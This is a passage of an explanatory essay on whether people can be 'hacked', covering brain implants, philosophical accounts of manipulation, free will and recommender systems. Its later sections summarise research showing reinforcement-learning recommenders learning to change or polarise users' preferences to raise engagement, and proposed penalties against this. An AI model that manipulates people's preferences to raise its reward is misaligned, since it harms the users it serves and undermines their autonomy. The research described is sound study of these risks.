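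Devices that write to the brain are older and far more common. Fleeting and colleagues estimate that surgeons have implanted at least 300,000 deep brain stimulators for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Tens of thousands of patients have a newer Medtronic model that also records brain activity, and since January 2025 doctors have been able to use closed-loop stimulation for Parkinson's disease in ordinary practice. *治疗难治性抑郁症，浙大脑机接口研究团队有了新突破* (邹, 2026) cites an industry insider who said that no implant anywhere is approved for depression. That seems to be true only of brain implants, because in 2005 the FDA approved an implant that stimulates the vagus nerve in the neck for treatment-resistant depression.

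Some devices stimulate the brain without surgery. The FDA cleared transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic coil against the head, for depression in 2008. In December 2025 it approved a headset from Flow Neuroscience that passes a weak current through the scalp and that depressed patients can use at home. Researchers are also exploring closed-loop stimulation to improve healthy people's thinking, according to a review by Miao (2026), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation*. Miao works in a department of military medical psychology in China, which suggests that governments have some interest in the field.

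### What mass manipulation would require

A manipulator who wanted to use implants would first need access to people's skulls. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called placing multiple mapping electrodes "a traumatic invasive procedure", though he thought scans might eventually replace it. Implants also need tuning for each patient. In an early study of closed-loop stimulation for Parkinson's disease, described by Fleeting and colleagues, eight patients needed an average of seven sessions each to get the settings right.

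Few healthy people would consent to deep brain stimulation to change their desires. In an American survey, the public rated it the riskiest and least acceptable kind of brain stimulation. A dictator could use force, but a state that can force surgery on someone can also imprison or threaten them, which is cheaper and doesn't require neurosurgeons. Brain stimulation headsets avoid surgery, but the wearer can take them off. A drug in the water supply would reach everyone, including the dictator's soldiers, in doses that depended on how much they drank, and any competent laboratory could test for it.

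People who already have implants face a more realistic risk. Doctors can adjust some stimulators over the internet, and a hacker or a dishonest company with the same access could change a patient's mood without another operation. Patients also depend on the manufacturer for batteries, repairs and software. Someone whose depression returns when the device stops would find it hard to reject the company's new terms.

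Screens are a much easier way to influence people without brain implants. A social network can reach 300,000 people within minutes, test a thousand versions of a message and drop the ones that don't work before anybody notices. Its influence on each person may be far weaker than an electrode's, but it requires no surgery and most people use the device voluntarily.

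## What makes influence manipulation, and when changing a preference is wrong

The fifth premise of Harari's argument is that hacking people wrongs them. Social networks can change what their users do without electrodes, but so can teachers and friends. To judge the premise, we need to know how manipulation differs from ordinary influence between people, and whether changing what someone wants can be wrong even if she is happy with the result.

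### Persuasion, coercion and nudging

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, illustrate the difference with a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late. If she argues that they would earn more commission, or offers them overtime pay, she is persuading them, because they can weigh what she says and refuse. If she points a gun at them, she is coercing them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option. They still understand their situation and choose sensibly within it. But if the gun is a convincing fake, she is also manipulating them, because they are wrong about their options.

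The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people choose, without forbidding anything or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers. Some nudges are more questionable. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate than if she mentions a 10% fatality rate, so she could use her wording to steer them toward the answer she wants.

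Defenders of nudges reply that a choice has to be worded somehow, and the owner of a social network could likewise say that something has to come first in the feed. Robert Noggle answers this defence with an analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). Passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

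### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on someone's decisions. In their example, you love martinis but shouldn't drink. One group of friends parades martinis in front of you, while another secretly arranges for you to come across articles about how fattening alcohol is. They argue that only the second group manipulates you, even though its influence is good for you, because you can't take a plan into account if you don't know about it. Their paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) also includes targeting and exploiting weaknesses in the definition. Their *Online Manipulation* treats this as the usual method and hiddenness as the only strict requirement.

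Yet a lot of apparent manipulation is open. Parents who tell their adult daughter that they will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York are obviously trying to make her feel guilty. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes a 1964 American campaign advertisement that showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and implied that Barry Goldwater would start a war. Viewers could hardly miss the appeal to fear. Susser and colleagues would reply that people who notice such pressure and give in have either faced an irresistible incentive, which is coercion, or acted on bad reasons. This keeps their definition consistent, but it excludes guilt trips, which most people would call manipulative.

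A second account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The clearest example would be subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which people buy cola because of a message they never consciously saw. Real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like that, and few real tactics bypass thought completely. A looser version counts any non-rational influence, but then gruesome smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview are also manipulation. For Sunstein, influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect. Susser and colleagues object that how much engagement is sufficient is itself a moral question.

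Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery, an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the decision. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and groundless suspicions. The account explains what lies have in common with guilt trips, which produce more guilt than the situation deserves. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk calls it the most influential account of manipulation, though he rejects it.

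Nagging is harder for Noggle to explain, because a teenager who nags for a new phone may wear his mother down without tricking her. In 2025 Noggle therefore widened his account to cover influence that works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, as the mother does if she buys the phone only to get some peace. Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle's 1996 account uses the manipulator's own, so a fanatic who sincerely believes in an imaginary danger isn't manipulating people when he terrifies them about it. Others use an objective standard, under which he may be manipulating them.

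Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is careless influence. On his definition, someone manipulates a person if he

1. aims to make her do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
2. disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator in this sense would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons. The definition covers both secret schemes and open guilt trips, and it depends only on what the manipulator does. Klenk objects that if manipulation must be successfully hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops being a manipulator as soon as the buyer sees through him. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem with the term "manipulative practices", which they use for strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation, whether or not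 they succeed.

Klenk's definition is broad enough to cover much ordinary selling and much of what parents do to get small children to cooperate. He accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. But if he is right, proving that a company manipulates its users doesn't prove that it wrongs them, so the fifth premise needs a further argument.

### Criteria for software

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses what to look for when the influence comes from an AI system whose designers may not have intended it. The paper examines four criteria for manipulation, finds problems with each, and doesn't settle on one definition.

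A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward during training. But it may never learn to act on that incentive, and an untrained system could do something manipulative by chance. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve its objective, which doesn't require consciousness. One sign of intent would be that the system changes tactics to keep its influence over someone. If manipulation didn't require intent, a single accident could count as manipulation, but researchers don't agree on how to measure intent in software.

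Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Few people know in detail how a feed works, and even its engineers don't fully understand it, so it's unclear how unaware people must be for its influence to count as covert. Harm means that people end up worse off than they would have been without the influence. Judging harm requires deciding which changes in people's beliefs and preferences are bad, which is politically contentious.

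### Three hard cases

The accounts give different answers in three cases that are close to what companies do or could do.

- A cosmetics company shows a teenager a skincare advert, clearly labelled as an advert, at a moment when software judges that she feels ugly.
- A video feed learns that a lonely man watches for longer after upsetting videos, and shows him more of them. Nobody at the company planned this.
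- A chatbot gets a woman to start saving for a pension. It uses only true arguments, which it selects because they work on people like her.

| Account | Advert at a low moment | Feed nobody designed to exploit | True arguments that work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence | Manipulation if she doesn't know about the timing | Not manipulation, because nobody intends it | Manipulation if she doesn't know how the chatbot selects arguments |
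| Bypassing reason | Only on the loose version | Only on the loose version | Not manipulation |
| Trickery | Manipulation if it is meant to make her feel worse about her looks than she should | Not manipulation, because nobody attempts it | Only if the selection is meant to give her a distorted picture |
| Carelessness | Manipulation if the company only wants a sale | Manipulation by the company | Manipulation if bad arguments would have done just as well |
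| Criteria for AI | Incentive and covertness, probably harm | Incentive, covertness and harm, but intent is unclear | Incentive, perhaps covertness, probably no harm |

The first case resembles a real controversy. In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when young people feel "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook called the report misleading and denied using the analysis to target advertisements. Susser and colleagues consider this the clearest example of a manipulative practice among the cases they discuss. The girl can learn from the label on the skincare advert that somebody is selling something, but not why she is seeing it now.

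Suppose the label added, "You are seeing this because you seem unhappy." The influence would no longer be hidden, but it might still work. Klenk describes a marketing expert who sees more and more adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is getting them but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Disclosure would help the teenager, since she could decide to look away, but the company would still profit from her bad mood.

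The timing itself isn't always objectionable. A charity could use the same software to show her a helpline number, and be just as secretive about how it chose the moment. If influence is manipulative because it is hidden, the two adverts are equally manipulative. On Klenk's account they can differ, because the charity may have chosen the moment to show her a genuine reason to call.

The main question about the feed is whether there can be manipulation without a manipulator. On Klenk's account the company is the manipulator, because it aims to keep the man watching and doesn't care whether he has any reason to. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways to attribute intent to an AI system, including the aims of its designers, the purpose of the product and its foreseeable effects. Judging by foreseeable effects seems the most useful, because it works like negligence in law.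 Once the company's own data shows that upsetting videos keep lonely people watching, it is a poor excuse that nobody planned it. Intent affects how much blame the company deserves, but it matters less for whether the feed needs fixing, because the man loses the same evenings whether or not anyone intended it.

The chatbot's arguments could mislead the woman even though they are true. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who tries to stop you boarding a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. Noggle's ideal for attention explains what is wrong with this, because the crashes will seem far more relevant to your decision than they are. But suppose that the pension really is a good idea, and that the chatbot gives her a fair picture and talks about her children because she cares more about them than about tax relief. It is then like a good teacher who chooses the explanation that a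 particular pupil will understand.

The teacher would drop an explanation if she found out it was wrong, but a chatbot trained only to increase sign-ups would have used bad arguments if they had worked better. The woman was lucky that the effective arguments were also good ones. She may have no complaint about this conversation, but she has little reason to trust the chatbot in the next one.

It may be best to judge a particular product without insisting on a definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests finding the feature that made someone complain of manipulation and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is seems justified. But manipulation can be wrong without harming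 its target, since people object to being manipulated even for their own good.

### What a click says about a want

The harm done by a feed is hard to assess partly because its users chose every video they watched. Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices. In the 1970s, Amartya Sen argued that people's choices alone can't reveal their preferences, because the same choice can come from very different states of mind. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen wrote that finding out what people prefer also requires other sources of information, such as introspection and discussion.

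In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) applies this point to social media. Suppose someone skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. He may like such videos. The video may have caught his eye even though he considers it a waste of time. He may have hated it but kept watching, or he may not have been watching at all because his spouse was talking to him. Software that records only the twelve seconds will respond the same way in each case, by showing him more videos like it.

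Brown quotes a simplified version of the formula that platforms use to score each post for each user:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

Here P is an estimated probability. The terms that raise the score are all forecasts of what the user will do, while those that lower it reflect what the platform thinks is bad content. No term represents whether the user wishes he weren't interested in the post.

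The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. Wanting another video is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want it is a second-order one. Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who takes a drug while wishing he didn't want it. Frankfurt calls him a "passive bystander" to the forces that move him, because he acts on a desire he rejects. On this view, people are most truly themselves when they act on desires they endorse.

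Brown argues that recommendation systems work against people's second-order desires by design, because they learn from behaviour, which is a poor guide to those desires. That is too strong, since a keen gardener who clicks on gardening videos may be glad to like them. But the conflict is common. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that Brown cites, 78% of participants set limits on their phones that they couldn't easily override, and kept the limits in use for weeks without being paid to. Screen time fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Many people evidently want to use their phones less than they do, though they kept most of their screen time even when they could easily restrict it.

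Recommendations can also help people to understand themselves. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters. This is close to what Harari believes an algorithm could have done for him at 15. Brown gives the software a smaller role, though, because the recommendations only prompted House to ask a question, which she answered herself.

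People can draw the wrong conclusions about themselves if they don't know why they are seeing something. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and limits contact with her conservative relatives to correct this. In fact, the software chose the posts because of where she lives. Brown therefore wants recommendation systems to explain their recommendations and prompt users to say what they would like to see, but admits that many users ignore the controls they already have.

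Second-order desires aren't always a reliable guide either. A man who wishes he preferred opera to football may only want to impress his colleagues. A feed could also change second-order desires. Suppose a woman who is embarrassed by her taste for angry political videos becomes proud of her anger after a year of watching them. Her first-order and second-order desires now agree, and she would tell a survey that she is getting what she wants.

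### The earlier self and the later self

Whether that woman has lost anything depends on what we compare her with. Her wants at the start of the year are a poor standard, because people's wants change anyway, often for the better. A boy who hates poetry at 12 may love it at 18 because of a good teacher, and nobody thinks the teacher wronged him.

Some researchers instead compare people's preferences with how they would have developed without the recommendation system. Carroll and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious what "without" means. It could mean posts in chronological order, random posts, a competitor's feed or no platform. People may also become more extreme without being manipulated, so even the right comparison wouldn't show which outcome is better.

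Carroll and colleagues also consider asking users. A platform could ask someone beforehand how much time she would like to spend on it next month, and afterwards whether she approves of how she has changed. But the two answers may conflict. If the earlier answer decides, a boy can reject poetry before he knows what it is like. But if the later one does, any influence thorough enough to make people approve of how it changed them will pass the test.

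Mr. B. agreed to deep brain stimulation to treat a disorder, but he didn't agree to the passion for Johnny Cash that came and went with it. He had one set of tastes when the stimulator was working and another when it wasn't, and it's hard to see why either should have authority over the other. This mattered little in his case, but it would have mattered much more if the stimulation had changed which political party he supported.

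A useful test is whether someone would still stand by a new preference after learning how and why she acquired it. This fits the worry of Susser and colleagues that manipulation keeps people from making decisions they can recognise and endorse as their own. Suppose a woman loves jazz because a friend kept playing it to her. Remembering this wouldn't bother her. If she found out that a record company had paid him to befriend her, she might still love the music, but she would have good reason to reconsider everything else he had recommended.

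The test fails for people whose standards have changed along with their tastes. A cult member may know exactly how the cult recruited him and be grateful for it. We should therefore also ask whether a person can still change his mind. Good teachers leave their pupils better able to disagree with them, and most friends leave each other free to meet other people. A cult discourages disagreement and isolates its members, and a feed may have a similar effect to a lesser degree if it gradually removes everything that might revive an old interest. Consent also matters, since someone who asks an app to get her interested in mathematics has little reason to object if it succeeds.

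### Whether free will is a myth

In a *Guardian* essay from September 2018, Harari argued that free will is a myth, which theologians developed to explain why God may justly punish sinners. He wrote that people have a will and make choices, but they don't choose their desires. Whom they marry or vote for depends on genes, biochemistry, family and culture, none of which they chose.

He also warned that the easiest people to manipulate will be those who believe in free will, because they will assume that nobody can predict or control their choices and so won't protect themselves.

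In *Is belief in free will dangerous?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2018), the biologist Jerry Coyne, who also rejects free will, points out that Harari attacks only "libertarian" free will, the idea that someone could have chosen differently in exactly the same circumstances. Coyne calls Harari's fear that people who believe in it are the most vulnerable to manipulation "farfetched".

Harari seems to conflate the belief that our choices aren't fully determined by earlier causes with the belief that we are too sensible to fall for advertising. A reader's comment under Coyne's post quotes the psychologist John Bargh, who cites research suggesting that people worry little about attempts to influence them because they think they control their own judgements. This supports Harari's point about overconfidence. But a strict determinist can be just as overconfident about advertising, and someone who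 thinks she controls nothing may not bother to resist it.

A more serious objection is that Harari's view of free will undermines his own warning. If manipulation is wrong because it takes away people's free choices, and nobody has free choices, then the manipulator takes nothing away. He only adds another cause to those of genes and upbringing. Stonestreet and Leander (2022), in *Can We Hack Humans?*, object from a Christian point of view that Harari "cuts the ideological ground out" from anything that could prevent the abuses he fears. They argue that human rights depend on the Christian idea of people as responsible moral agents.

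Some of the harm from manipulation doesn't depend on whether people have free will. A woman who loses her savings to a manipulative gambling app is poorer whether or not she could have chosen otherwise. But such losses don't explain what is wrong with manipulating her into doing something harmless.

Compatibilists, who hold that people can be free even if all their choices have causes, can explain how manipulation differs from other influence. Suppose two people sign the same loan agreement, and earlier events fully determined both signatures. One would have refused if the interest rate had been higher. The other would have signed at any rate, because a salesman had worked him into a panic. Only the first person's decision depended on whether the loan was a good idea. The salesman damaged the other's ability to respond to reasons, an ability people can have even if all their choices are caused.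 Susser and colleagues similarly describe autonomy as "not the absence of influence, but the presence of self-government".

Opponents of compatibilism reply with the manipulation argument. In one version, a neuroscientist secretly replaces all of a man's values and desires, and the man then reasons flawlessly from the new ones. Most people would say he isn't free. The opponents argue that if everything has a cause, nature and upbringing gave everyone else their values in much the same way, so nobody is free. Compatibilists must either find a relevant difference between him and everyone else or accept that he is free.

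However, the argument is about replacing someone's whole character, and companies and governments currently can't do anything close to that. Ordinary manipulation leaves most of a person's values and judgement intact. The borrower who panicked can reread the agreement the next morning and see, by his own standards, that he shouldn't have signed it.

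## How a recommendation system can learn to change what people want

A recommendation feed might shift a person's tastes a little at a time. It might do so without anyone planning it, if changing users' tastes raises the number that engineers train the system to increase.

### How a feed chooses what to show

A commercial recommendation system typically works in five steps.

1. The system picks out candidates, perhaps a thousand items from many millions.
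2. A model predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, such as the chance that she will like, share or hide it.
3. A formula multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to give a score.
4. The system ranks the candidates by score and shows her the top ones.
5. It records what she does, and the company uses these records to retrain the model.

X (formerly Twitter) published the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X explains in its notes on the code that the feed draws candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a search of everyone else's posts. A transformer adapted from the language model Grok then predicts the chance of each kind of engagement with a post, and a weighted combination of these chances gives the post's final score.

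The ranking depends heavily on the weights. In the formula that Brown quotes, a predicted like counts for 1 and a predicted comment for 3. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a photograph of her friend's baby and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For a post that insults her favourite politician, the chances are 5% and 8%. Likes and comments then add 0.23 to the photograph's score and 0.29 to the insulting post's.

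Baby: 1 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.23

Insult: 1 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.08 = 0.29

The insult ranks higher, although she would be commenting to complain about it. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that found a similar error on X, where the algorithm treats outrage as interest. A platform can correct for some of this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that Twitter's earlier formula gave a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested".

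### Why companies reward engagement

The fourth premise is that companies have the motive and the reach to steer millions of people. The motive is financial, since a platform that sells advertising earns more when its users stay longer, and a shop earns more when its customers buy more. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes engagement metrics in the recommendation system, daily active users at the company and quarterly revenue in the market.

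A recommendation system can learn to change people's preferences even if nobody involved wants it to. The system scores better when preferences change in a profitable direction, and its training then reinforces whatever caused the change.

### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this danger widely known. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the key passage from his book *Human Compatible*. Russell says that the way for an algorithm to get as many clicks as possible is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like to click on.

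A recommendation system can choose items more successfully for people whose clicks are easy to predict. Russell believes that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. The items a system shows people also affect what they want later. A system that learns to get more clicks may therefore learn to show people whatever makes them predictable, even though it has no political aims.

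A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but earns the company nothing. The profitable user reliably clicks on something the platform has plenty of. Whether people with extreme views do so is an empirical question, and Russell offers no data on it in the passage.

He thinks such changes are already happening, and includes the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Computing's *Social media* reports that he claimed in his BBC Reith Lectures that social media algorithms have been more successful than any dictator at changing what people take in. His argument supports the weaker conclusion that a system could be rewarded for changing people. Whether a particular system would learn to do so depends partly on how far ahead it is trained to optimise.

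### An example with ten rounds

Suppose an app shows a man one video in each of ten rounds. Item A is a kind of video he already likes, and he clicks on it with probability 0.6 every time. Item B is unfamiliar. If the app shows it in every round, he clicks with probability 0.4 in the first three, acquires a taste for it, and clicks with probability 0.9 in the other seven.

A: 10 × 0.6 = 6 expected clicks

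B: 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.5 expected clicks

A system that looks one round ahead compares 0.6 with 0.4 and picks A. It makes the same comparison in every round, so the man never sees B and never comes to like it. A system that plans over all ten rounds picks B, which changes what he likes. The two plans tie if there are five rounds, and B is better if there are six or more.

The planning system can work without any understanding of taste, as long as it has records showing that people who got B several times in a row clicked a lot afterwards. Engineers can train a system to exploit such patterns with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

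Nothing in the numbers shows whether the change is good for him. B could stand for chess lessons or for conspiracy videos.

### Making users easier to predict

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a system can become more accurate either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

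The second way can work without changing anyone's mind. If inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away from a news site, the remaining readers are more extreme on average, even though their own views haven't changed. So when a platform's users are more extreme on average than they used to be, the reason may be only that moderates have left.

Training a system only on the immediate result of each choice normally keeps it from learning to change its users, because the benefit of changing them comes later. Krueger and colleagues showed that this protection can fail. In one test, a program repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round but raised it by a full point in the next. A program trained only on the current round should defect, and simple learners almost always did.

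The researchers then trained many copies of the program side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the programs now often learned to cooperate. Each program still learned only from the current round, but those that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and the researchers copied them. Programs using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated persistently in three of five runs even without this selection.

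Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. With selection, the recommendation system became accurate sooner, and its simulated readers' interests changed faster and further. The simulation was programmed so that seeing an article always made a reader more interested in its topic. It therefore tested whether a training method would exploit changes in readers' interests, and it can't show how much real readers' interests change.

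The proposed fix, context swapping, moves each program between copies of its environment so that it doesn't benefit from its own earlier actions. It worked well in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

### A system that polarises people first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it "user tampering" when a system manipulates people's opinions to get more engagement later. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes at least some recommendations that it wouldn't have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can simulate that condition, but an outside auditor would find it very hard to test a real platform this way.

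Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users and had a Q-learning system send each of them 30 political posts, each chosen from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. They cite research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can make people more partisan, so in their simulation a post from the other side raised a user's chance of later clicking on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

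The system learned to treat left-wing users in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the posts, it tested what they liked. In the second quarter, it mostly sent them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half, it sent them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise the centrist, so it sent him what he liked. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who had not been part of the training.

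This is good evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm can discover such a strategy without anyone suggesting it, but it is weak evidence about real platforms because the researchers built in the effect that the system exploited.

The polarising strategy also got only about as many clicks as a much simpler program, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source. Yet the system kept learning the polarising strategy whenever the researchers retrained it. A company could therefore avoid such a strategy without losing many clicks, but it can't assume that a system won't learn one just because the benefit is small.

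### A penalty for changing preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies check a new recommendation system before releasing it. A company would train a model on records of what users saw and chose. It would then use the model to estimate how users' preferences would develop under the new system, and compare this with changes it considers safe. The paper suggests two standards for the comparison: the preferences users had at the start, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

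The company can also build these standards into what the system maximises:

value = V(current) + a × V(initial) + b × V(random)

V measures how appealing the user's choices are according to the user's current preferences, their initial ones, or those they would have had with random recommendations. The weights a and b set the strength of the two safeguards.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose tastes drifted towards whatever was easiest to satisfy. They gave the three terms equal weight.

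| System | Judged by current preferences | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences under random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system led almost everyone to the same tastes. Users were very happy with its recommendations by their new standards, but the recommendations were worthless by their original ones. With the penalty, users' tastes stayed much closer to both standards.

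The penalty reduced the planning system's engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this reduction as slight, but an advertising company would not consider it slight. A company whose system currently looks only one step ahead would lose less, about 8%.

Carroll and colleagues treat random recommendations as only a rough substitute for having no recommendation system. The penalised system can also be expected to do better on the three scores in the table, because the researchers trained it to raise them.

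### Which preferences to protect

A fix like this requires someone to decide which of a person's preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a man called Bob, who initially values watching a conspiracy video at −100. Watching one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each later one at +100. His total is 0 after two videos and +100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of his satisfaction, as he feels it at the time, will therefore convert him if it looks at least three videos ahead.

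The paper proves a more general result for a simple setting where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after changing. If the system can get a higher average reward after the change than before it, changing the person is the best policy for any system that plans far enough ahead. In the ten-round example, 0.9 is higher than 0.6, so a longer plan makes B even more attractive.

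No single time horizon rules out every kind of bad influence, so companies can't solve the problem simply by keeping their systems short-sighted. A system that optimises only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system with a longer horizon may avoid clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences a system should serve, and find problems with all of them. Serving Bob's initial preferences protects him only if the system learns them before he sees any conspiracy videos. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, serving those preferences means keeping him one and drawing him back if he starts to have doubts. Asking him again later, or serving his final preferences, doesn't solve this, because if he has been converted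 thoroughly enough, he will approve of the result.

The most cautious approach is to influence people only in ways that every version of them would prefer over having no system, which in Bob's case means doing nothing.

A company that has decided whose preferences to protect must still find out what those preferences are, and it can't learn that from clicks alone. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent what people value and why, but concede that the work is still mostly theoretical.

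In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) distinguish four layers of preference: momentary urges, practical goals, identity and lasting values. They argue that designers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets and regulate how a system affects them over time. Among other requirements, they say, changes should be limited and people should endorse them on reflection. Any limit would have to cover the total change as well as each step. A system that moved someone 1% of the remaining distance towards a new view each week would move them about 40% of the way in a year.

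### What users can do themselves

Users could instead try to train the system. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out mathematically how hard this is for people whose behaviour doesn't match their interests. In the model, a deliberate part of the mind decides whether to start on an item, and an impulsive part decides how long to continue.

One of Shirali's examples is someone who wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens to ten songs in a row when she starts with the singer, but only five when she starts with calm music. A platform that maximises listening will play the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the platform, she has to refuse the singer more than half the time, so that the singer averages fewer than five songs, and each time she refuses she misses music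 she would have enjoyed.

Whether it is worthwhile for a user to try to steer the algorithm depends on how much she cares about later recommendations. Shirali shows that users who look ahead beyond a certain threshold can steer the algorithm, while the algorithm in effect steers everyone else. A small extra effort that the platform can observe, such as clicking a button that does nothing else for the user, can lower this threshold considerably. The model assumes that the user's interests stay fixed throughout a session, so it explains how a feed can serve the wrong desires but not how it creates new ones.

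### How far ahead real systems look

One objection to Russell is that many recommendation systems in use don't plan far enough ahead to benefit from changing what people want. Engineers at Pinterest, a site where people collect pictures, explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) why planning is difficult. They write that reinforcement learning needs huge amounts of data and has to choose among an enormous number of items. A reward that suits the home page may not suit search. Return visits are a poor training signal because they are rare, come late and are hard to trace to a particular recommendation.

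Pinterest's solution is to reward a recommendation for what the user does in the rest of the session. When someone opens a picture and then moves from one related picture to the next, which the company calls a "rabbit hole", the recommendation that started it gets credit for later actions such as saves and downloads. Actions that come sooner count for more. The system also penalises pictures that users open and abandon within a second.

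Pinterest chose these signals because they correlate with return visits. Its engineers tried to predict from one day's behaviour which users who had been active at most one day a week would become regular visitors. Their model scored an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. In live tests, the new rewards increased engagement and return visits, and Pinterest now uses them in its home feed, search and notifications.

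The system therefore optimises only one session ahead, but its rewards are proxies for something that takes weeks. Other researchers are working on longer horizons. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) reports that a system trained on the value of a whole session did better than conventional ones in estimates from recorded data. The objection is getting weaker as companies find ways to train for later engagement.

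Optimising over a longer horizon can be good for users. After accounting for how much each person saw, Wang and colleagues found that skimming many topics was a poor sign that someone would return, whereas saving pictures was a good one. People probably save pictures they value. But the engineers measured what users did, not what they wanted, so the results can't show whether anyone's tastes changed.

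### Whether tastes are too hard to move

The forum post that quotes Russell makes a different objection. Its author accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change people, but doubts that current ones do. Changing people is hard, so any gain from it might be too small to distinguish from noise, or tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. The author also distinguishes changing preferences from giving information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may start clicking on all its videos even though they had always wanted videos of that kind.

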